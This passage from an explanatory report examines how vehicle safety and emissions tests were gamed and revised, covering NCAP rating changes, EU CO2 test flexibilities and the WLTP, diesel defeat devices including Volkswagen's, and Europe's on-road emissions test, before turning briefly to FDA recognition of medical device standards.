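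IIHS used crash records from 2012 to 2020 that did not identify small overlap crashes, so the 12% is an average over all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the redesigns helped only in those crashes, the risk of death in them would have had to fall by almost half to produce that average. That is possible, but IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and the redesigned vehicles were also generally newer. The listed adjustments do not include model year, so better belts or automatic brakes may account for some of the difference.

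Both GAO's study and this one suggest that crash ratings are more useful for identifying bad cars than for ranking decent ones. Buyers gain some safety by avoiding the lowest grade but, on these numbers, almost none by choosing a car rated "good" over one rated "acceptable". Carmakers improve safety more by redesigning or withdrawing the worst models than buyers do by comparing the best.

### Who decides when the ratings change

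Once almost every car passes a test, the test has to change to keep pushing carmakers to improve. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian-protection test and four driver-assistance technologies to NCAP from model year 2026, the program's first major upgrade since model year 2011. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' trade group, asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA granted a delay of one model year that September in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

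The group's best argument was that NHTSA had not published the procedure for the pedestrian test, so firms might pay for redesigns and tests that later did not count. NHTSA agreed. The group also complained that plain pass marks would not help buyers compare cars that passed. NHTSA saw some merit in graded scores but refused to wait for them, and noted that pass marks had worked before. The share of vehicles with a forward collision warning that met NHTSA's criteria rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. NHTSA also rejected the argument that most cars should be able to pass at the start, because NCAP informs buyers and does not set a legal minimum.

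The carmakers therefore influenced the date of the new tests much more clearly than their content. They were not the only cause of the delay, because NHTSA also wanted time to finish its databases and trial tests. The delay changed little for driver assistance, since carmakers could still earn credit for 2026 models that passed the new tests, but it set back pedestrian protection ratings by a year. Euro NCAP had rated pedestrian protection since 1997, while the first American results came out only in September 2026, when NHTSA announced that 102 models from ten manufacturers had met the criteria.

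Carmakers also supply some of the results, since they earn credit for driver-assistance technology or pedestrian protection by attesting that their vehicles pass. GAO's old comparison of crash tests gives a rough idea of the risk. Where the carmaker's star rating differed from NHTSA's, the carmaker's was higher 70 times and lower 50 times. Chance could explain this slight tilt in the firms' favour, but it is a reason for NHTSA to keep checking their results.

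The revisions have continued in 2026. In May NHTSA proposed adding automatic brakes for reversing, and it later extended the comment period by 30 days at the Alliance's request, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced. The agency has also proposed dropping a rollover manoeuvre and a test of whether side air bags injure people sitting too close to them, because it believes both older tests have achieved their original goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA* notice. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* adds that NHTSA wants to end the air-bag test because its results were difficult to reproduce and had shown no correlation with real injuries. Carmakers had been submitting results for up to 30 test positions per vehicle, so ending the test would save them much work, and buyers would lose very little if NHTSA is right about the correlation.

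## Why official car emissions drifted from emissions on the road

European carmakers also produce most of the results in the official test for carbon dioxide (CO2), which the UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015) described as "never officially re-checked under real-world conditions". Between 2001 and 2016 the official emissions of the average new car in the EU fell by almost a third, while its emissions on the road fell by only about a tenth. Carmakers' lawful choices about how to run the test explain most of that difference.

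### A drive on rollers

Wind, hills and temperature all change how much fuel a car burns, so two runs on an open road rarely give the same result. Laboratories get more repeatable results by running the car on rollers while a driver follows a speed trace, a graph of the required speed at each second. Instruments measure the CO2 in the exhaust. Almost all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO2, so fuel consumption can be calculated from the same measurement.

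A car tested on rollers stays in place, so no air pushes against it. The rollers therefore have to resist the wheels with the force the car would meet on a road at the same wheel speed, called the road load. Manufacturers usually measure this force with a coast-down test, in which a driver takes the car up to about 130 kilometres an hour on a track, puts it in neutral and lets it slow down.

*Road load determination of passenger cars* (Kadijk and Ligterink, 2012) gives an example from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in which a 1,700-kilogram car takes 8.35 seconds to coast from 125 to 115 kilometres an hour. Its kinetic energy falls from 1.025 to 0.867 megajoules, so air and friction absorb about 19 kilowatts. That is a force of 563 newtons at 120 kilometres an hour. At 20 kilometres an hour the force is only 133 newtons, because air resistance is much lower.

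Any error in the coast-down carries over to the laboratory test. If the car rolls too freely on the track, the rollers will apply too little resistance and the engine will burn too little fuel during the test, however carefully the laboratory runs it.

The EU introduced the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) in 1992, according to Volkswagen's *New standards for consumption values*. In this test, the car covered 11 kilometres in 20 minutes at 20 to 30°C, with the air conditioning and heated seats off. It accelerated gently and stood still for a fifth of the time.

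UN Regulation No. 83 sets out the rules for the test. Governments adopt these rules in the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Only governments vote there, but carmakers' associations send experts to the discussions, much as companies do at ISO. It is uncertain how much of the test's original speed trace those experts supplied. Governments last amended the cycle in the 1990s, and they share the blame for leaving it unchanged for so long.

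The test's gentle speed trace made official figures too low from the start, but it stayed the same, so it can't explain why the gap with road emissions widened. Either the cars or the way firms tested them must have changed.

### The lawful flexibilities

The NEDC rules left many details open, and carmakers learned to settle each one in their own favour. *Collusion to weaken fuel economy regulations* (2015), by the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment, quantifies the effect of four of these choices.

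| Flexibility | Why it lowers the official figure | Estimated effect on CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sloping test track | The rules did not correctly average uphill and downhill coast-downs | 4% |
| Test mass | Rollers could simulate a standard weight class instead of the car's own weight | 4% |
| Declared value | A firm could declare a figure 4% below the one it measured | 4% |
| Battery charge | A freshly charged battery spares the engine the work of charging it | 2% |
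| Tyres, wheel alignment and bearings | The car rolls more freely in the coast-down | No separate figure |
| Temperature | A car that has stood in a warm room starts with less friction | No separate figure |
| Speed tolerances | The driver can smooth out the trace within the permitted margin | No separate figure |

The four known effects multiply, so three reductions of 4% and one of 2% leave about 87% of the original figure (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.98). A car that would otherwise be rated at 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km) gets an official value of 130 g/km.

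Those estimates come from an opponent of the carmakers, but Kadijk and Ligterink's measurements suggest that they are about right or even too low. They ran coast-downs on eight cars, mostly from rental fleets, with ordinary tyres and normal wheel alignment. The road load of the six newer cars averaged 37% above the manufacturers' figures. For two older versions of the same models, it was 19% above. This suggests that firms were making more use of the rules over time, though two cars are a very small sample.

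They then put five of the newer cars on rollers and drove the official cycle. With the manufacturers' road loads, the cars emitted 12% more CO2 than their makers had declared. With the realistic road loads, they emitted 23% more. A car with an official value of 130 g/km would therefore emit about 160 g/km in the same test. TNO (2016) later found a similar gap in another set of cars. In its independent tests by the official procedure, the cars emitted 20 g/km more than their official values, before any correction for the road load.

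Some of this freedom is hard to avoid. A coast-down takes place outdoors, so the rules must allow for weather, and no driver can follow a speed trace exactly. In a study of the test that replaced the NEDC, TNO (2014) called the remaining flexibilities necessary for efficient testing. Random errors should raise the result about as often as they lower it, but a firm that wants a low result and runs the test itself can use the whole tolerance to lower it. The 4% deduction is the clearest example, because a firm could take it without changing the car.

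European testing services had little reason to stop this drift. Manufacturers chose and paid the services that supervised them, and the services competed for the work, according to Transport & Environment's *Manipulation of Fuel Economy Test Results by Carmakers*. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency took cars from the assembly line and tested them itself, and could order recalls and impose fines. The European Commission's High Level Group of Scientific Advisors, in *Closing the gap between light-duty vehicle real-world CO2 emissions...* (2016), found no comparable independent scheme in the EU.

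### What drivers' fuel records show

Europe had no official measurements of fuel use on the road, so researchers used records kept by drivers. Drivers who use the German website Spritmonitor.de fill the tank, then record the fuel added and the mileage at every later stop. Dividing total fuel by total distance gives the car's real consumption, which researchers compare with the official figure for the same model. The CO2 gap is the difference as a percentage of the official figure.

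*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) combined data from Spritmonitor and 13 other sources, including company fuel cards and magazine road tests, covering about 1.1 million cars in eight countries. Most of the team worked at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. They found that the gap had grown from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2016. A 2019 update with the same title (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues) gave slightly lower figures, 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, and confirmed that the gap had stopped growing after 2015.

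Worse driving is an unlikely explanation for the growing gap. People who log every tank of fuel may not drive like everyone else, but if they are unusually careful, they presumably were in 2001 too, so their care would not explain the trend. Spritmonitor's results also matched those of a German household survey designed to represent the population. The Swiss motoring club TCS has tested about 20 popular models a year and reports that neither its driver nor the driver's style has changed, yet the gap it measured still grew by about 35 percentage points in two decades.

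The gap also tended to jump when a firm redesigned a model. In 2013, according to Transport & Environment, it rose from 20% to 30% for the Volkswagen Golf and from 22% to 38% for the Ford Fiesta. Changes in driving habits are unlikely to explain jumps that coincided with redesigns.

Some cars could beat their official fuel figures on the road when driven very economically. In 2014 and 2015, the magazine *Auto, Motor und Sport* drove 600 cars this way over a 275-kilometre route. The Commission's advisers report that cars from five manufacturers used less fuel than in the official test. Cars from seven other brands used 10% to 14% more.

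The growth of the gap wiped out most of the official progress. The average official value fell from 170 g/km in 2001 to 118 in 2016, or from 100 to 69 if 2001 counts as 100. Adding the gap for each year gives:

road emissions in 2001 = 100 × 1.09 = 109

road emissions in 2016 = 69 × 1.42 = about 98

Emissions on the road thus fell by 10%, while official emissions fell by 31%. If the gap had stayed at 9%, road emissions would have dropped to about 75, also a 31% fall. A regulator can correct for a constant gap by multiplying every result by the same factor. Buyers would still have trouble comparing cars, because the gap differs between models.

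The gap between official and on-road emissions widened from about 15 to 50 g/km, so its rise as a percentage did not come only from the fall in official emissions. The gap grew fastest after 2009, when the EU replaced a voluntary arrangement with binding limits on each manufacturer's average emissions, backed by penalties. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, then fell by about 3% a year. The industry met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early.

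### How much of the progress was gaming

Some new technology saved fuel on the road, but saved more in the test. A stop-start system switches the engine off when the car is stationary, which saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car is stationary for a fifth of the time. This is designing to the test, as when manufacturers strengthened car bodies on one side. Gaming, such as using a sloping test track, lowers the official figure without improving the car.

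In a 2019 review, Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap between official and road emissions to gaming of the official test. One study they cite estimated that road loads accounted for more than a third of the gap, and another estimated that laboratory tolerances and flexibilities accounted for more than half. Transport & Environment calculated that official emissions fell by 31 g/km between 2008 and 2013 while road emissions fell by only 13.6 g/km, and blamed manipulation for the entire difference of 17.4 g/km. This overstates the role of manipulation, because the difference also reflects stop-start systems and the growing use of air conditioning.

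The same group estimated that General Motors delivered less than 30% of its official improvement on the road in those years, whereas Toyota, Renault and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, each delivered more than 60%. Firms evidently chose whether to use every flexibility. Doing so was a cheap way to meet the target, so a firm that reported realistic values put itself at a disadvantage.

*Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) used sales data from 1998 to 2011 to study how carmakers responded to the EU limits. It found that they cut official emissions by 14% through new technology and gaming the emissions test, rather than by selling more small cars or making cars less powerful. Reynaert concluded that the policy missed its emission target and did not make society better off overall.

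Gaming the tests kept car prices down because it costs less than building better engines. But buyers also paid more for fuel than they expected, about €400 a year for a new car in 2016 by the ICCT's estimate. In a summary of his model, Reynaert argues that proper enforcement would have raised car prices and cut both profits and consumers' gains, but that the reduction in CO2 and other harms would have been worth more than those losses. His data end in 2011, before much of the gap had opened, so they probably understate how much carmakers came to rely on gaming.

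### The replacement cycle

A working group in the same UNECE forum developed the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), with support from the EU and Japan. The forum adopted it in March 2014, and the EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to almost all new cars a year later. The group based the speed trace on 800,000 kilometres of recorded driving. It also tightened the rules on test mass, tyres and temperature, and added a correction for the battery's charge. Most of these changes raise the measured CO2, although a new rule for changing gear lowers it.

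Carmakers took part in this work as technical experts. According to Transport & Environment, they opposed a 2017 start and lobbied for a long delay. The EU kept to 2017, so they had little visible influence on the date. One carmaker, PSA, went further than the new test required and worked with Transport & Environment, another environmental group and a certification company on a 92-kilometre road test. The average results came close to the real fuel use of PSA's customers.

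The WLTP narrowed the gap between official and on-road emissions. For cars built in 2018, ICCT (2024) put the gap at 7.7% under the WLTP and 32.7% under the old test. But by 2022 the gap under the WLTP had grown to 14.1%.

### A target that depended on the carmakers' own results

The EU had set its CO2 target of 95 g/km for 2020 and 2021 based on the NEDC, but the same car would show higher emissions in the WLTP. EU law required manufacturers' targets to be of "comparable stringency" under the new test, so officials had to convert between the two scales.

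The Commission's researchers built a computer model to estimate each car's NEDC value from its WLTP test. This raised the question of whether the sloping tracks, weight classes, battery charging and 4% deductions were errors to remove or part of the bargain that carmakers had accepted. Transport & Environment obtained governments' written answers from 2015. Germany and Italy wanted the model to allow for all four, as did ACEA, the European carmakers' association. France supported three and the UK two, and neither opposed any. The Netherlands rejected all four, and Sweden rejected two.

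ACEA had a point. The EU had chosen 95 g/km when everyone used the old test with its known weaknesses, and removing those weaknesses from the model would in effect have tightened the limit without a vote. But firms had widened the gap after the limits became law, and legislators had hardly agreed to that in advance. The 2017 rules were a compromise. The model left out some of the old advantages, including the speed tolerances, but a manufacturer could still declare an NEDC value up to 4% below the model's result. In *The changeover from the NEDC to the WLTP*, Kasten and Blanck (2017) of Germany's Öko-Institut expected the converted values to be up to about 10% higher than the old ones.

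They also found a larger flaw in the way the rules set each manufacturer's target for 2021:

WLTP target for 2021 = NEDC target for 2020 × (average WLTP value in 2020 ÷ average NEDC value in 2020)

Suppose a firm's cars average 95 g/km in the NEDC, exactly on target, and 115 in the WLTP. Its target for 2021 is 95 × 115 ÷ 95, or 115. If it declares WLTP values 5% too high, both its average and its target rise to 120.75. The firm can declare the true values a year later and appear to have cut emissions by about 5% with the same cars. Overstating WLTP emissions didn't make the 2020 target harder to meet, because officials still used NEDC values to check it. Lowering the NEDC value helped the firm even more, because it made the 2020 target easier to meet and loosened the 2021 target.

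Carmakers unusually had a reason to report higher emissions. The ICCT concluded that the rules allowed firms to inflate the ratio and may have encouraged them to do so. Outsiders could not tell how much any firm had inflated it, because the public data did not separate the values that firms measured from those they declared.

ACEA and its German counterpart, the VDA, also recommended setting the 2025 target as a percentage cut from the 2021 level, which would carry forward any inflation in that level. Kasten and Blanck worked through an example using 73 g/km in NEDC terms, the midpoint of the range the European Parliament had suggested for 2025. If WLTP values are 1.05 times NEDC values, which was close to the ICCT's estimate of a fair conversion, the WLTP target should be 77 g/km. If carmakers reach 2020 with a ratio of 1.25, a percentage cut gives a target of 91 g/km. The ratio of 1.25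 was an assumption, but it had some basis, since Commission scientists had simulated the cars sold in 2015 and found an average ratio of 1.22.

### Fuel meters and plug-in hybrids

Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and mileage. Garages and manufacturers pass on the readings, and the European Environment Agency publishes them. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

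For combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, the gap grew from 18% to 19%. Spritmonitor data showed a similar rise over the same years, but from only 11% to 12%. The similar rise supports the older research on the trend, and the lower figures suggest that volunteers' records understate the gap. The meters so far cover fewer than one in six of the cars registered in 2023, so the latest figures are less certain.

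For plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or an engine, the gap was 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023. The main cause is the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume to be electric, which rises with the car's electric range. For example, a simplified plug-in hybrid might emit 150 g/km on its engine and nothing from the tailpipe on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its official value is 30 g/km. If only 30% of its driving is electric, it emits 105 g/km, and the gap is 250%.

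The percentages look extreme partly because the official values are small. At the average gap for 2023, a plug-in hybrid rated at 30 g/km emits about 150 g/km on the road, roughly as much as a combustion car rated at 126 g/km. That is still a poor result for a car that counts as one of the cleanest in its maker's fleet. The switch to the WLTP may have widened the gap. Pavlovic, Tansini and colleagues (2017) found in *The Impact of WLTP on the Official Fuel Consumption and Electric Range* that plug-in hybrids with larger batteries tended to get lower CO2 values in the new test than in the old one.

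Carmakers have a better defence here than they had for the sloping tracks, because they don't decide whether owners plug in. The Commission's scientific advisers listed charging habits among the factors manufacturers cannot control. A driver whose employer pays for petrol has little reason to charge at home. A lower utility factor would also raise the official emissions of a well-designed car whose owners charge it every night. ICCT's *Plug-in hybrid vehicle CO2 emissions* (2021) attributes most of the gap to infrequent charging, but adds that heating and air conditioning also reduce the share of electric driving.

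This defence explains why the gap exists, but it doesn't justify the credit. A utility factor is a forecast of how owners will use their cars, and the meters now show that it was far too optimistic. Manufacturers can use the forecast to meet their targets even though the cars' actual CO2 emissions depend on what owners do. The EU plans to adjust the factor in 2027, which will raise the official values of plug-in hybrids and make the targets harder to meet for firms that rely on these cars. Díaz and colleagues want regular reviews after that, so that the factor follows actual use.

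Between 2018 and 2023, new cars' official average emissions fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 15%, because of the growing number of battery electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

EU law also requires the Commission to work out by the end of 2026 how it could use data from the meters to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap grows. The ICCT thinks the data would allow this as early as 2027. Under such a rule, a firm that improved its test results without cutting its cars' emissions on the road would get no closer to its target.

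## Cheating on emissions tests and the move to road testing

A carmaker that measures road load on a sloping track gets a misleadingly low CO2 figure, but the engine runs the same way in the laboratory as on the road. Some manufacturers went further and programmed engines to run more cleanly under test conditions than in ordinary driving. They did this to pass tests for nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases that form when fuel burns in air.

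Manufacturers had practical reasons to turn down emissions controls outside the test, because every technology for limiting NOx from a diesel engine has a drawback. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some exhaust back into the engine so that less NOx forms, but it can clog engine parts. A lean NOx trap stores the gas and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) breaks NOx down with urea, which the owner has to top up. By turning these systems down, a manufacturer can sell a car that costs less to run or needs fewer repairs.

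### What counts as a defeat device

EU law has defined a defeat device since 2007. The definition, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022), covers any element of design that senses a variable such as temperature or speed, uses it to change how the emission controls work, and makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows three exceptions: the device is needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the vehicle safe, it works only while the engine starts, or the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it operates.

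The software need not recognise a test to count as a defeat device. American law uses similar wording. In 1995 General Motors settled for $45 million over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The devices increased carbon monoxide emissions whenever the climate control was on. The standard American city test runs with the air conditioning off, so it would not have shown the increase.

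Poor hardware is harder to classify. In the British Transport Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), James Tate of Leeds University explained that a lean NOx trap that starts a test empty can hold the NOx produced during the test. In real driving the trap often fills up, and NOx escapes. A trap that is too small doesn't sense or switch off anything, so it seems to fall outside the definition, even if the car pollutes as much as one with illegal software. The same EU regulation separately requires cars to comply in normal use, but for years no official test measured their NOx on the road.

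The main legal dispute was over emissions controls that weaken in cold weather. In 2017 Volkswagen updated the software of a diesel van that an Austrian company had bought in 2011, to replace an earlier, illegal program. After the update, exhaust gas recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. Outside those limits it fell gradually to zero. The seller argued that all makers of diesel vehicles of that generation did the same, and that the German approval authority had accepted it. The seller also said the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5°C warmer than the air outside, so recirculation worked fully down to an outside temperature of 10°C. But Germany's average annual temperature is 10.4°C, so even by that account recirculation would be reduced for much of the year.

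The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) that such software is in principle a defeat device, because temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe. The exception for engine protection applies only if the device prevents an immediate risk of damage so serious that driving becomes dangerous, and if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved it. Preventing clogging and ageing is not enough. Even a device that meets these conditions is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions, since the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

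Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022) reported that Volkswagen said the ruling confirmed its software was legal. The judges had left the Austrian courts to decide the facts, but the ruling gave Volkswagen very little room to argue that the software was legal. Volkswagen has a better excuse for the update than for its original software, because a regulator had examined and approved the update.

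### The truck engines of 1998

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled charges that they had sold about 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. Together they held 95% of the US market. According to the Department of Justice, the engines met the NOx limit in the official 20-minute test but emitted up to three times that limit on the highway. The government put the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, the amount 65 million cars would emit. The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million. Most of the money was for cleaner engines and rebuilding old ones.

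The truck engine makers denied cheating. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, executives said the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known about their electronic controls for years and had approved the test procedure. Margo Oge, who ran the agency's office for vehicle emissions, replied that EPA had learned of the practice only in 1997. One company's engine had failed a test that year, and the agency had examined it more closely than usual. The agency had also begun using devices that measured a truck's emissions on the road.

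The companies settled, so no court decided who was right. They said they did so because a legal battle would be long and expensive, and they needed EPA's certificates every year to keep selling engines. The disclosure rules favour EPA's account, though. Environmental Law Reporter explains that manufacturers had to report any device that altered the emission controls, so that an engine's emissions in normal use would match the test results used to certify it. Oge said none of the companies had filed such a report, and none of the executives quoted in the article pointed to one.

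EPA then added two tests. One runs the engine at a series of steady speeds and loads. The other, the "not-to-exceed" test, can take place on the road and requires emissions to stay within 1.25 times the laboratory standard across a wide range of conditions. Most of the companies had to meet similar requirements from October 2002 under their settlements, but EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution from 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000) applied the new tests to the whole industry only from model year 2007. The agency had wanted to start in 2004, but Congress had required four years' notice for manufacturers, which ruled that out. EPA chose 2007 after manufacturers raised concerns about the stability of the rules, so the industry did influence the date.

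The not-to-exceed test also missed most real driving. For example, it excluded periods when the exhaust system was cooler than 250°C, which is when SCR works badly. According to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel emissions, less than 10% of the data from a typical truck counted, while driving at low load could account for more than half of its NOx over a working day. EPA decided to replace the test from model year 2027 with one that averages emissions over successive stretches of driving. The new test covers a much wider range of operation (ICCT, 2023).

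In July 2026 EPA proposed to relax the 2027 rules. The proposal would let manufacturers sell up to 5% of their engines without meeting the new standards and would no longer require emission credits for those engines, according to FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. A group of states and cities objected in August that the proposal would increase pollution (California Attorney General (2026)).

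### Three diesel cars in California

The 2007 road test applied to heavy engines. American rules still required only laboratory tests for ordinary cars. In November 2012, the ICCT asked for road tests of American diesel cars. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible, and was not acting on a suspicion of cheating. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the award was only about $69,000.

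The team tested three cars from model years 2012 and 2013. A portable instrument on board measured exhaust gases while a driver followed five routes: a motorway into Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official city test at a California state laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the US limit of about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

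| Car | NOx control | On the five routes | In the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | SCR | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | SCR | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the mountains | No result reported |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the makers of cars A and B. On its long trip, car B emitted an average of 0.26 g/km, 16 times its laboratory result.

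Several innocent explanations fit the data badly. The researchers had found no fault codes in the cars and had compared the portable instrument with the laboratory's. The engines were already warm on the road, whereas the official test includes a cold start, which usually raises NOx. Car A emitted only 19% to 90% more while burning soot out of its particle filter, far too little to explain emissions of 15 times the limit. Car B stayed below the limit when cruising on flat road, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory.

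Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of using a defeat device, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. The final report came out in May 2014. A voluntary recall followed in December, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars had a defeat device. The company later said that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide had it. The software could detect a laboratory test and switch the emission controls to a mode that met the limits, but it turned them down on the road.

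More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the official test follows the same speed trace every time, in a narrow range of temperatures, so software can recognise it. The results were also highly repeatable (the standard deviation across car B's three runs was only 0.002 g/km), so a regulator could have run the test many times without seeing a failure.

The American authorities imposed a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion on Volkswagen, among other measures. Most of the cars were in Europe, but by early 2019 no EU member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Some member states used other laws. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000,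 the legal maximum. By July 2022 the scandal had cost the company more than €32 billion.

### Europe's road test

Volkswagen's software was only part of Europe's problem. After the scandal, several governments retested diesel cars from many makers and found that almost all of them exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times. Nick Molden, whose company Emissions Analytics tests cars independently, told the Transport Select Committee that cars driven through the official laboratory cycle on a real road emitted roughly one and a half to two times as much NOx as in the official test. In more typical driving they emitted about four times as much. The gentleness of the official cycle therefore seems to account for at least as much of the gap as the way firms prepared cars for the test. A few cars met the limit in typical driving, so meeting it was technically possible.

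European officials had known about the gap for years. In 2011 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that diesel cars on certain test routes emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limits for NOx. The Commission set up a working group the same year to design a new test, and in October 2012 the group chose to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. Members of the group supplied most of the European data for a study of 15 diesel cars by ICCT (2014).

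The resulting Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test takes place in traffic and has urban, rural and motorway parts. A car passes if its average NOx stays below the limit both over the whole trip and in the urban part. Because the route and traffic vary, software cannot recognise the test from a fixed pattern of speeds.

The emissions limit is higher on the road than in the laboratory, where it is 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) for a diesel car. Regulators set the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a conformity factor, which is meant to allow for the lower accuracy of portable instruments.

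| Version of the rule | Conformity factor | Diesel limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's first proposal | 1.6 | 128 mg/km |
| First stage, all new cars from September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Second stage, as first agreed | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Second stage, all new cars from January 2021 | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km |

Member states voted for the factors of 2.1 and 1.5 in October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke. Carmakers had asked for higher factors and more time, arguing that portable instruments are less accurate, road conditions vary, and firms need years to redesign engines.

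Instrument error justifies some allowance, since a car that emits exactly 80 mg/km would otherwise fail whenever the instrument read slightly high, but it can't justify a factor of 2.1. The later factor of 1.43 allows 34 mg/km for instrument error. The first stage allowed 88 mg/km, and the extra 54 gave carmakers more time to comply. They had already had plenty of time, because the 80 mg/km limit had applied to new models since September 2014, under a 2007 law that required compliance in normal use.

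Firms can also design cars to use up a published allowance. If the instrument reads accurately, a car that emits 110 mg/km always passes the second stage, although it exceeds the laboratory limit by more than a third. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EPA also applies a margin when it judges road tests, but does not write it into its regulations. American firms therefore cannot design a car to use up the margin so precisely, though they are also less certain what will pass.

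The European Parliament could have vetoed the factors, but narrowly voted not to in February 2016. It had opened an inquiry into the scandal two months earlier. In April 2017 it adopted the inquiry's findings, including that most carmakers had used defeat devices and that approval authorities had not checked for them. Manufacturers could also test a new model many times before inviting the official testers to the final run.

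Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to raise a limit that legislators had set. The EU's highest court overturned that judgment in January 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, without deciding whether the factors were lawful.

### Cleaner cars, and what the test leaves out

Even the lenient first stage required a large improvement. Diesel cars approved under the Euro 5 rules averaged about 800 mg/km on the road, and early Euro 6 cars about 450. By November 2018, according to the German motoring club ADAC, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had met the new standard by staying below 168 mg/km in the road test, at least 63% less than the early Euro 6 average. The auditors credit better exhaust treatment, especially SCR, without which diesel cars could not have passed.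 They add that emissions could have fallen further under the 128 mg/km limit first proposed.

Repairs to older cars achieved much less. Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine recalled vehicles on a laboratory motorway cycle and found that new software had cut NOx by an average of 25%. The cars still averaged 590 mg/km, more than three times the Euro 5 limit.

The road test does not cover temperatures below −7°C or aggressive driving, and the auditors warn that firms may design cars for the permitted range and let emissions rise outside it. Two later rules make this riskier for them. Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to declare any strategy that changes the emission controls in particular conditions, much as American engine makers had to before 1998. Authorities must also test some cars already in use, though the auditors calculated that the Netherlands might have to check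 the exhaust of only three a year. Environmental groups and other outsiders may test cars too, but portable equipment costs about €80,000, plus the cost of each test.

In 2023 the EU cut the conformity factor for NOx to 1.1, lowering the on-road limit for diesel cars to 88 mg/km. Euro 7, the next set of rules, became law in 2024 and applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It adds limits on particles from brakes and minimum requirements for how long batteries last. The Commission had proposed lowering the NOx limit for diesel cars to 60 mg/km, the level for petrol cars, but carmakers opposed stricter exhaust limits, and governments and the Parliament kept it at 80. Europe has made new diesel cars much cleaner since 2014 without lowering their laboratory limit for NOx.

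## Medical device standards: which patients and conditions were tested

The temperature of an emissions test matters as much as the limit, because a diesel car can pollute much more at 5°C than at 20°C. For medical devices, the choice of patients matters as well as the test conditions. A hip implant or an oxygen sensor may work well in the people and positions that a standard specifies, but badly in others.

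### How FDA recognises a standard

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices firms may sell in the United States. A 1997 law gave it the power to recognise consensus standards. FDA published its first list of recognised standards in February 1998, according to *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2014), an FDA notice updating the list. FDA regularly adds, replaces and withdraws standards, and published its 64th list of changes in June 2025.

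RAPS's *Global Medical Device Regulatory Strategy*, a handbook for people who prepare such applications, describes how a group of FDA specialists assesses whether a standard can help to meet a particular requirement and may recommend recognising all or part of it. Anyone in the device industry may propose a standard. FDA has committed to answering such requests within 60 days and publishing its reasons, according to HHS, its parent health department. FDA can therefore accept a committee's instrument but reject its threshold, if its staff notice the problem.

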